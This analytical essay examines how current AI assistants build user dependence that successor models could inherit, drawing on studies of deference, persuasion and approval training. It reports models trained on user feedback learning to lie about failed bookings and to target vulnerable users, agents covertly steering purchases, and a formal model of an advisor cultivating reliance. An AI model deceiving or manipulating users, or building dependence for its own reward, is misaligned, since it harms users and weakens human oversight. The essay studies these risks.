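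Proponents can reply that those institutions may remove people from decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026), a paper about governance around 2049, argues that institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. In its account, selectively amplified outrage makes public deliberation look inefficient, so institutions delegate more to AI, and people lose the skills and standing to object. If that is right, public anger could speed up the process that Jedlička expects it to slow. The paper's argument is about a possible future, and it includes no observed case of the whole sequence.

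Supporters and opponents of AI may also be harder to tell apart than a history of machine-breaking suggests. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects people's values less well, important work could drift away from those values even while humans take part in all of it. Sharma and colleagues distinguish this structural loss from the individual cases they measured, so their conversation data can't show that it is happening.

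The speed of the social response matters most for inheritance. The social mechanisms Jedlička describes may take years or decades, while a developer can change a model overnight. Public resistance could leave a dangerous successor with fewer users and permissions to inherit, but it would probably be too slow to take them away once the successor had them. Jedlička also says his argument doesn't rule out an attempted AI takeover.

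Other parts of his paper support the inheritance argument. He describes how early choices become hard to reverse, as when the British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846. He expects early decisions about training data and rules of behaviour to leave "foundational imprints" on successor systems, which would then inherit traits as well as users. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people and firms whose income depends on AI and who would defend its expansion. They would presumably resist closing the channels.

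### Where the two sides disagree

Some of the disagreement depends on how long a loss of influence lasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence over their civilisation and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. A successor that misuses its position for a month and then loses it would not permanently disempower people by this definition, though it could still do great harm.

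The inheritance argument fails if successor systems never have stable, harmful goals, or if the inherited channels add little to what those systems could do anyway. Sceptics therefore don't need to be right about every point below.

| Point in dispute | Sceptics would predict | Proponents would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Models' misbehaviour stays inconsistent, or testers find a stable aim before release | At least one widely used successor has a stable aim that testers miss |
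| Counterfactual value | A dangerous model does about as well without inherited channels | For a year or more, such models do much better with an inherited audience and permissions |
| Control by developers | Developers withdraw a suspect model within days | Developers explain the warning signs away and keep the model in service |
| Trust | Users soon stop following advice when the service gets worse | Users keep following it unless the harm is obvious |
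| Social response | Laws and organised resistance reduce assistants' access before far more capable models arrive | Assistants' access keeps growing despite protests |
| Recovery | Firms and individuals can take work back within weeks | Taking work back gets harder and more expensive every year |

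## Whether today's models need goals of their own

According to the inheritance argument, a later system will have the dangerous goals, and today's models may have none. If so, something other than dangerous goals must be building the channels of influence today. There are three possible explanations, which people often confuse.

One is *convenience*. Oberman describes someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. They are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows the route turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct it alone. She still chooses where to go, and neither the assistant nor its developer had to intend for her to become dependent.

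Another is *approval*, because developers train models partly on what users and paid raters like. If people think better of an assistant they already rely on, this training will strengthen whatever makes them rely on it, even if the model has no concept of influence.

The last is *purpose*, in which a model seeks more influence over people as a means to some aim of its own.

All three causes could operate in the same product, but they have different effects when the model changes. Reliance that grew from convenience will probably pass to any successor that is about as useful. If approval training is the cause, the developer can change the training. A model that builds influence on purpose might resist such a change, and it would already be the kind of system that, according to the inheritance argument, will only come later.

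### What training for approval produces

Researchers described harmful influence without harmful intent before assistants were common. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) considers a recommender system built to keep people watching. The system might steer them into a long video series because people who have already spent hours on something tend to continue. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, describes a fictional company whose "email helper" drafts replies and privately explains why each one is a good idea. Users feel that the helper is supporting them through a tricky social situation, but they come to distrust each other, which the company never intended.

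*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that produced such effects. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. After each batch of conversations, they retrained the model on the ratings, then ran another batch.

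In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage those who would reward it. Even when only 2% of users were open to such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and gave the others proper advice.

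The model had ordinary safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. Random sampling produced some harmful replies, and training reinforced them within a few rounds, so the model didn't need a prior plan to manipulate anyone. But Williams and colleagues designed the simulated ratings to reward harm, and they call part of the set-up unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. The experiment is therefore good evidence that approval training can produce manipulation nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that such training makes people dependent over months.

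Some companies do train for longer relationships. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, eight of which were released on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team collected conversations with each version, trained other models to predict which replies people would find engaging, and used those predictions to train the next version. One signal was whether the user wrote back within ten minutes. In week-long trials, seven of the eight public versions raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on the team's measure of engagement depth.

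People can engage with a model without relying on it. Someone who chats for longer with a fictional character, for example, may follow none of its advice. Still, each new model in this series inherited its predecessor's users and learned from its predecessor's conversations how to hold people's attention.

The evidence on dependence comes from other products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites multiple studies in which products optimised for engagement, such as some AI companions, fostered psychological dependence. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which examines the use of chatbots for mental health, describes a drift from practical use to "intimate reliance". It contrasts chatbots with therapy, where the time between sessions lets patients practise coping alone. One participant noticed that every chat ended with a series of questions. Another used character chatbot platforms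 less after learning how the chatbots manipulate people who try to say goodbye.

### Why purpose is hard to detect

Williams and colleagues also gave their trained models a hidden scratchpad to reason in before answering. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but far more often the models gave strained justifications for whatever training had rewarded. Innocent reasoning in a scratchpad therefore doesn't show that a model isn't manipulative, and scheming reasoning may also be a by-product of training distorting the reasoning. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

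To test the approval explanation, testers have to change a model's training, because just telling the model to please the user isn't enough. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that statements such as "user satisfaction is your primary metric" appeared to have no effect on frontier models in six tasks. It distinguishes these statements from incentives with real consequences inside the task, such as a penalty that reduces the model's payoff, and warns against concluding that incentives in general don't matter.

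A developer could train two copies of a model, one with users' ratings and one without, and assign them to new users at random for several months. If people came to rely more on the copy trained on ratings, approval would explain their reliance better than convenience. If they relied equally on both, convenience would be the better explanation.

To tell a goal from a habit left over from training, testers would need situations where a model would lose approval by gaining influence. A habit should weaken there or appear clumsily. A model that pursued influence for its own ends should keep seeking it across unrelated tasks and try new methods if the old ones stopped working. The best current evidence falls short of showing this. Redwood Research described the misbehaviour it reviewed as increasingly like score-seeking but still somewhat incoherent.

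### When the goals are the company's

A model can also serve someone else's aims. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes a condition in which users trust an AI agent that appears supportive while it pursues goals misaligned with theirs. The harms it lists are covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. In each case, the user's trust gives power to whoever sets the agent's goals.

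Erickson had introduced the idea a year earlier, using advertising as the example. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) stages conversations in which a person with symptoms of depression asks ChatGPT how to feel better. One answer ends with a visible advertisement for mattresses. Others include a product in the advice itself, first a "refreshing Pepsi", then a named antidepressant, and finally vodka for a "quick boost". Erickson wrote prompts to get these answers and doesn't claim that they occur otherwise. The examples illustrate how people can discount a visible advertisement but may mistake a product included in the advice for a recommendation.

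AI companies have since moved towards advertising. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), an essay on security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes the turnabout at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling".

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how well such steering can work. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose a book to receive from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a conversational agent running on one of five frontier models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used search chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, little more than the 20% expected by chance, while those whose agent promoted the sponsored books chose one 61.2% of the time. Most participants didn't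 notice the promotion, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than 10% detected it.

A book is a low-stakes choice, and people may resist more when they choose a doctor or a pension. But the researchers gave the models the aim of influencing which book people took, without the models having any such goal of their own. A company could do the same with any model that follows instructions, without retraining it.

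This version of the inheritance argument doesn't depend on its most doubtful forecast. A company's interest in revenue is stable and outlasts any one model, and the company already holds the channels. But people can sue a company, regulate it or take their business elsewhere, so this version is less likely to end in a permanent loss of human control. *AI and Trust*, also on Schneier's website, predicts that people will mistake AI services for friends and that the corporations behind them will take advantage. It calls for governments to regulate those corporations, but such regulation would do little about an aim that a model had acquired by itself.

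The law is also incomplete. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a conversational AI owes its users no fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty a lawyer owes a client. Under such a duty, an assistant would have to disclose conflicts of interest and could not use what it knows about people in ways that harm them.

### How patience makes dependence pay

Oberman's model puts the approval explanation into mathematics. His advisor wants nothing except approval, and he asks when it would pay such an advisor to make a person dependent. Reliance follows the same equation as before:

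εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here, ε is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, δ is the share of reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly a message builds reliance. Because η multiplies 1 − εₜ, each message shifts only a share of the behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice.

In each round the advisor picks one of two messages. An *answer* is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance (η = 0). A *cultivating* message is engaging but slightly less useful. It builds reliance at strength η and gets c less approval in that round.

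The advisor's reward each round is q + αε. Here q is the approval the message earns for its content, and α measures how much reliance adds, on the assumption that people who already defer to an advisor question it less and rate it higher. The advisor's patience is γ, a number between 0 and 1. Approval in the next round counts γ times as much as approval now, approval in the round after that counts γ² times as much, and so on. A γ of 0.95 means the advisor looks roughly 20 rounds ahead, and 0.99 means roughly 100.

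Cultivation is therefore an investment. The first cultivating message to an independent person costs c and adds η to ε. From the next round on it returns αη, an amount that shrinks as reliance fades and as the future counts for less. The total return is γαη / (1 − γ(1 − δ)), and it exceeds c only if γ is above the patience threshold

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

An advisor at or below this threshold does best by always answering. If reliance never fades, a more patient advisor does best by cultivating from the start and then stopping once ε reaches

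ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ(1 − δ)) / (αηγ)

The advisor stops cultivating reliance because a person who already follows most of its advice leaves little more to gain. If reliance doesn't fade, ε̂ approaches 1 as γ approaches 1, so an extremely patient advisor aims for almost complete control. If reliance does fade, ε̂ is only an upper limit, and the best stopping point is lower.

Oberman gives an example with α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, which makes γ* about 0.909. At γ = 0.95, the advisor gives up 0.1 to send the first cultivating message and gets back 0.19. Once ε reaches about 0.47, another message would return only 0.1, so the advisor stops. If a tenth of reliance faded each round and the other numbers stayed the same, γ* would be exactly 1, and cultivation would not be worthwhile for any advisor, however patient.

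The person in the example chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy task worth 0. Alone, they would always choose the hard task, but the advisor's messages push them toward the easy one. If the advisor's influence is ε, the person is guaranteed only 1 − ε per round, whatever the advisor does. That guarantee falls to 0.53 when ε reaches 0.47.

If a kind advisor recommended the hard task every time, the person would lose nothing, but they still could not guarantee more than 0.53 if the advisor changed its behaviour. Oberman writes, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". The same applies to a change of model, because a harmless assistant's good conduct does not protect its users from a successor that receives the same influence.

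The example also doesn't explain why the advisor pushes the easy task. Doing so brings it no extra approval, since approval depends only on the kind of message and the level of reliance. Oberman assumes the direction of the push. Approval can therefore explain why a system would build influence, but the reason to use that influence against someone has to come from elsewhere, such as the company's aims or a later model's.

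### Checks, caps and memory resets

Suppose a developer certifies at launch that a person hardly follows the advisor, and that no single message can shift the person's behaviour by more than the current ε. Oberman proves that every later message will pass the same check, because the messages themselves raise the limit. He also shows that the starting ε can't usefully bound the eventual loss, because for any bound short of total loss, some sufficiently patient advisor can exceed it while passing every check.

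A *cap* keeps ε below a fixed level that the conversation can't change. It limits how much a person can lose of what they could otherwise guarantee, but the limit may be loose. With γ = 0.9 and a cap of 5%, the formula still allows a loss of 5 out of a possible 10, because small effects accumulate over many rounds.

A cap also can't undo harm. One of the paper's examples includes a bad state that nobody can leave, comparable to having sold a house. If an advisor at the 5% cap pushes towards that state every round, the person has only about a 10% chance of avoiding it for 45 rounds. The advisor also still has a reason to take another step of cultivation as long as the cap leaves room for one.

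A *reset* returns ε to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds, which may be too few for cultivation to return more than its cost. In the worked example at γ = 0.95, a cultivating message at the start of a 15-round session returns about 0.097, just under its cost of 0.1. In a 16-round session it returns about 0.102. The best strategy therefore includes cultivation in a 16-round session but not in a 15-round one. Like the cap, the reset leaves earlier harm in place.

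Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, which makes it sound easier than it is. The influence coefficient has to return to zero, but it reflects the user's behaviour, and deleting the assistant's notes doesn't change the user's habits. The delivery coordinator who sends drafts after a glance would probably keep doing so. Oberman allows for this with a starting level above zero, so a trusting user's coefficient stays high after a reset.

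### What a more patient successor would gain

Oberman considers only one advisor. The following illustration, which is not in his paper, keeps the numbers from his example and adds the assumption that a person's reliance passes unchanged to the new model.

The first advisor has a γ of 0.95. It cultivates for 64 rounds and stops when ε is about 0.47. The developer then replaces it with a model whose γ is 0.99, perhaps because the company has begun to reward satisfaction over much longer relationships. This successor has reason to cultivate until ε reaches about 0.90. That would take 229 rounds from zero, but it takes 165 from the inherited level because the predecessor has already completed the first 64.

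At one message a day, that is a head start of about two months. The starting level matters more, because the successor directs 47% of the person's behaviour before it has cultivated any influence itself. A successor with a γ of 0.9 would discount future rewards too heavily ever to cultivate influence, but it would start with the same share and keep it for as long as reliance didn't fade.

Even slight fading changes these results a great deal. If δ is 0.01 and the successor only answers, the inherited reliance halves in about 69 rounds. If the successor cultivates every round instead, ε still can't rise past 0.5, because at that level each round's loss cancels its gain. Reaching the target of 0.90 therefore depends on reliance never fading. To estimate how much a successor would inherit from today's assistants, researchers should measure how fast people's reliance fades, as well as look for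 goals in the models.

### Where the model may mislead

Approval may not rise with reliance for everyone. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what ChatGPT users write about its flattery. One user complained, "I can't trust its evaluation". Only about 1.29% of the discussions reported a problem with trust, and some users defended the flattery as good for people in distress. But the percentage may not reflect how many users stopped relying on ChatGPT without posting about it. If reliance added nothing to approval, α would be zero and the advisor would have no reason to cultivate reliance.

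Another assumption in Oberman's model probably makes it too reassuring: the advisor gives up some approval whenever it cultivates, so only a patient one does. In practice, flattery may please people immediately. *Position* (2026), a paper on users' well-being, argues that developers train models on judgements of which reply is better within a single session, and that this favours agreement and validation even where they harm people later. If cultivation loses no approval, c is zero and so is the patience threshold. A system that looked only one round ahead might then build reliance, and 15-round sessions would not prevent this. The manipulation in the experiment by Williams and colleagues appeared in conversations of one or two turns, which fits this worry better than it fits long-term investment.

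The theorems also describe the best possible strategy, which training may never find. Ratings from single sessions carry little information about how a reply affects rewards a hundred messages later. Even if each model optimizes only for the short term, a company can select for longer-term effects by comparing models over weeks and keeping the one people return to. In that case, the weight on future rewards in the equations describes the company's selection process rather than the model's own goals.

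The model leaves out competing advisors, who might warn the person or offer a better answer, and two ways the person might change. The person might come to want the easy task and choose it without any push. They might also lose a skill, like the driver who can no longer plan a route and is worse off without help. Setting ε back to zero wouldn't restore that skill. Either change would outlast the assistant that caused it, and a lost skill would make the person more dependent on whichever assistant came next, including a rival company's.

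The equation also has no term for which model sent the messages. It treats reliance as a property of the person, so it can't predict whether someone who noticed that the assistant had changed would follow the new one 47% of the time or start checking again.

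## How far people already defer to assistants

Oberman's equation requires a value for how much of a person's behaviour follows an assistant. Nobody seems to have measured this for a real product, but researchers have measured four things that bear on it: how often people hand decisions to an assistant, how easily AI changes their opinions, whether they come to prefer it for emotional support, and how well they work without it afterwards. An assistant can influence someone in one of these ways without the others. For example, a chatbot can change someone's mind about a tax during an experiment that they never think of again, and an accountant who has forgotten how to build a spreadsheet may have no feelings about the assistant that builds it for her.

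### Handing over decisions

The broadest evidence on deference comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied 1.5 million conversations held on the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations in which deference was hardly an issue, such as purely technical work. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on seven scales.

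Three of the scales concern what could go wrong. In *reality distortion*, the assistant confirms beliefs that are false or unfounded. In *value judgement distortion*, the user lets it decide what is right or wrong. In *action distortion*, the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to an ex-partner. The ratings measure only the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next. The other four scales record circumstances that might make harm more likely. Anthropic published approximate rates for all seven:

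| Pattern | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User is vulnerable, for example in a crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Emotional attachment to the assistant | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence on it for daily life | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
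| Treating it as an authority over oneself | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe deference is therefore rare, but milder forms are not. Across all three levels of severity, about 3% of conversations showed some potential for action distortion. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, the most common use.

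These are shares of conversations and can't be converted into shares of people. Someone who talks to Claude three times a day has about 1,100 conversations a year. If severe reality distortion were spread evenly, that person would have a better than even chance of encountering it at least once in that time. If it happened mostly to a small group who talk to Claude for hours, almost no one else would encounter it. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show which of these is the case or whether the same person deferred more than once.

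The ratings are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human rating in over 95% of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A conversation that a person rated mild would count as within one level even if the model rated it moderate.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had actually been led astray. A user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted in a way that didn't fit their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking advice may not go back and tell the assistant.

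Users asked the assistant "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", got a definite answer and usually accepted it without being pushed. Anthropic describes this as people "voluntarily ceding" their judgement and Claude going along with it. In the most severe cases of dependence, users asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed, though most of these people still had some human help.

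### Why the trend has no agreed cause

To see whether deference was growing, Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps those for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

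People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the kind of people who rate them may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about them, so personal conversations could make up more of the sample without becoming more common. Users may also have grown more comfortable discussing their troubles. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rate rose within those topics too.

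Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase built up over several months, and a new model alone should cause a sudden step. This matters for inheritance because a step would suggest that deference depends on how a particular model behaves, so the next model could reverse it. If users were instead forming a habit and carrying it from one model to the next, deference would grow slowly across several models. The data fit that explanation, but they fit a change in who gives ratings equally well.

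Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. This gives some support to Oberman's assumption that reliance raises approval, though nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

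Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would reinforce the pattern. Developers often train an assistant with a *preference model*, which scores replies by how much people would like them. The team wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over someone's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and let a preference model choose the best. The chosen replies were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as the average reply. Training with this preference model would therefore have neither worsened the problem much nor corrected it.

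### Persuasion by a stranger

Deference starts with the user's request, whereas in persuasion the AI has a position and tries to move the user towards it. The best evidence on persuasion comes from experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four, in which 6,923 participants held almost 19,000 conversations.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The best of the ordinary online workers who served as persuaders received £10, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

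| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice and the tournament itself | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours | 8.3 points |
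| 43 of the same debaters, later | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI models | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 points |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, the persuaders who made the most claims changed opinions the most.

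Whether the claims were true made little difference. Participants said that accurate and inaccurate partners had "lied or made things up" about equally often. This weakens the sceptics' argument that a successor would lose users by misleading them, at least for factual claims that users don't check and that cause them no visible harm.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

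In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions a second time, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision made about four and a half months after the first.

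### Why one conversation isn't a channel

An influence channel is a lasting arrangement, and these experiments were deliberately designed without one. The researchers recruited the participants, paid them to talk and ended the conversation. The participants had not chosen the persuader and had no reason to consult it again. To influence the same person again, an AI would have to find them and get another quarter of an hour of their attention, and most of its earlier effect would have worn off by then.

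If the effect faded at a steady rate, it halved about every three and a half months. This rate can't replace the fading term in Oberman's equation, because it describes how quickly an opinion returns to where it was, while Oberman's term describes how quickly a person stops following an advisor. Someone might forget an assistant's arguments and still ask it for advice every day.

Like Barnes, sceptics about AI manipulation doubt that brief contact changes many minds. They consider the threat of extreme persuasion weak for now and would prefer research on long-term influence and dependence. The experiments give them some support, because participants had little at stake in their opinions on the policies, and the money they gave away came from a small bonus they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite 59 earlier experiments in which political advertisements had small effects,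 whatever the message or audience. A conversation has a larger effect than an advertisement, but few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger.

Still, 48% of participants who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. Even an effect that lasts a week can change a vote or purchase made within that week.

The difficulty of getting people's attention is the part of the sceptical case that matters most for inheritance. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, across digital content, the number of people who see a message varies much more than how persuasive the message is. This makes an inherited audience more valuable, even if any single conversation has little effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question of whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase an effect for future work.

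### Turning to AI for comfort

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that researchers ran with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, for five minutes a day. Some discussed personal matters, some discussed non-personal topics, and some chose their own topics. At the start and the end, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues.

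Among those who had discussed personal matters, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. In the group that could talk about anything, preference for a human fell by 5.4% and preference for an AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people who had kept to impersonal topics. The researchers had not instructed the model to offer emotional support.

Shi and colleagues interpret this as *path dependence*, in which earlier choices make some later choices more likely. Someone who gets a kind answer from an AI at midnight learns that it can give one, and is less drawn next time to a friend who may be asleep or busy. They also argue that people start turning to AI for emotional support by accident. For example, a worker who asks for help with a tense email and complains about the colleague who caused it gets sympathy as well as a draft. About a quarter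 of American users say they have turned to AI for emotional support, but such exchanges make up only about 3% of conversations with general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The experiment supports the claim about path dependence better than the claim about accidents. If people often drifted from work into confiding, one might expect some change in the group told to avoid personal topics, though that instruction may have prevented it. The other evidence for drifting comes from discussions in an online community for people with AI companions. These discussions can show how some of those relationships began, but not how many people ask for help with an email and never confide in the assistant.

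The participants also only reported whom they would rather talk to. The experiment, as Shi and colleagues describe it, doesn't show whether they called their friends less often or whether the preference lasted beyond the 28 days.

In the severe cases that Sharma and colleagues found, users treated the assistant as a boyfriend, a wife or a soulmate. Some wrote "memory files" with names, anniversaries and a shared history so that the relationship could continue in a new conversation. Another model could read the same files, so these users had in effect prepared for a successor, though they might not accept it.

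### Whether people check

Relying on an assistant is safest when people check its answers. To study whether they do, researchers usually give participants some wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews such experiments, including one with bad suggestions about nutrition and another with a difficult quiz in which a chatbot mixed invented answers with correct ones. Some experiments record whether people accept the wrong answer, and others record whether they ask further questions about it. Whether people accept an answer doesn't always show whether they checked it, since a person may check carefully and still be fooled, or may reject a wrong answer by luck.

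*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice made participants less willing to admit they didn't know something. Admitting this is often safer than making a confident mistake. The effect appeared even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

People don't accept everything an assistant says, however. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), who found that people defer to an AI's moral advice, "but not blindly". Users in the Claude conversations objected more often to plans and scripts than to moral verdicts. They may find it easier to recognise a message that doesn't sound like them than an unfair judgement about their partner.

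Researchers could test whether people check answers more when they learn that a different model is answering. They could plant the same errors before and after an announced change of model and compare how many people catch them. If the number stayed the same, people would have carried their trust in the old model over to the new one.

### What people can do without it

Marchal and colleagues warn that badly designed agents could cause people to lose cognitive skills. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) tested part of this concern in randomised trials with 1,222 people. In tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, participants did better while they had AI help. When they had to work without it, they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up.

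Help was assigned at random, so it must have caused the difference. But a person who gives up sooner will score worse even if they have forgotten nothing. Liu suggests that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers, so they get less practice at struggling with a problem. If so, patience may be the first thing people lose, and it could return faster than a forgotten skill. Its loss would still affect how a firm copes with a day without an assistant.

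*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI spent less time on mathematics problems and retained less knowledge. It attributes the loss to *cognitive surrender*, in which a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with very little scrutiny. In *cognitive offloading*, by contrast, a person gives a tool one narrow task, such as long division, and still works out how to solve the problem. Calculators and search engines mostly encouraged offloading, which would explain why they saved time without the same loss of knowledge. The study infers surrender from the pattern of results, which varied with the students' age and with supervision. The effect of supervision suggests that the loss can be avoided.

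Office workers also already have skills that students are still learning. The delivery coordinator could write a polite email long before she had an assistant, whereas a student who skips the exercise never learns the skill. Evidence that AI interferes with learning is therefore weaker evidence that experienced workers will forget what they know. It may apply more to the people who replace them, who could start their careers with an assistant and never learn to do the work alone.

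### Which effects depend on the model

The rates of deference come from conversations with one company's product, about 60% of them handled by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic believes the patterns are "not unique to Claude", but Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to differ between providers because models behave differently and attract different people. A successor would inherit users accustomed to asking "what should I do?", but its own training would determine whether it decided for them or helped them decide. Anthropic reports that flattery and excessive agreement have declined with each generation of its models, so the same users could encounter less of the behaviour that misleads them.

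The experiment on emotional support used only GPT-4o, and some people grew attached to that model in particular. But its central question was about talking to "an AI" in general. A preference for talking to an AI could benefit the next version of ChatGPT or a competitor, if it were about as good at listening.

The experiments on political opinions used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so they provide some evidence about current AI in general, while the donation result concerns only Claude Opus 4.6. A successor inherits the previous model's users but has to be persuasive itself, and the opinions the previous model changed will mostly have changed back.

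Lost skill and lost persistence pass to a successor most clearly, because they are changes in the person.

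## Assistants built into operating systems, search and office software

Someone who no longer has the patience to work without an assistant will use whichever one is closest, and on most phones and computers a company has already chosen it. *Default placement* means that an assistant opens unless the user chooses another. It may answer when someone holds down the home button or says a wake word, write a summary at the top of a search page, or appear in a pane beside a document. People can come to rely on such an assistant without having chosen it, and very few will have chosen the model behind it.

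### Who decides which assistant answers

Srinivasan points out in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that a button or wake word selects a service before the user can compare it with any other. The company that controls the button therefore decides which service responds first, and often which model generates the answer.

| Way in | Who decides which assistant answers | Who picks the model behind it |
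|---|---|---|
| Home button or wake word on an Android phone | Google and the phone's maker, unless the user changes the setting | Google, where the assistant is Gemini |
| AI answers on Google's search page | Google | Google |
| Copilot in Windows or beside a Word document | Microsoft and, at work, the firm's administrator | Microsoft |
| Siri on an iPhone | Apple | Apple, which can use another company's model |

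According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), about 60% of European mobile users have Android devices, and many of the functions that make an assistant useful on them are almost exclusively available to Google's Gemini. Gemini can respond to a spoken phrase, use what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps. A rival assistant installed on the same phone can't do most of this.

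People who use Google Search get a new model without opening an assistant. On 19 May 2026, Google moved its conversational search to a model named Gemini 3.5 Flash and redesigned the search box, according to *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026). Users didn't have to change a setting. Google handles more than 90% of general searches in Britain, including questions to AI services that draw on search results, according to ABC Money's *CMA analyses feedback on proposed Google search user choice requirement* (2026).

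Microsoft makes the operating system, the office programs and the assistant, Copilot, so it can move Copilot's button or change the model behind it without negotiating with a phone maker or a competitor. At work, an administrator may have a say in whether employees get the assistant, but employees mostly find it already there.

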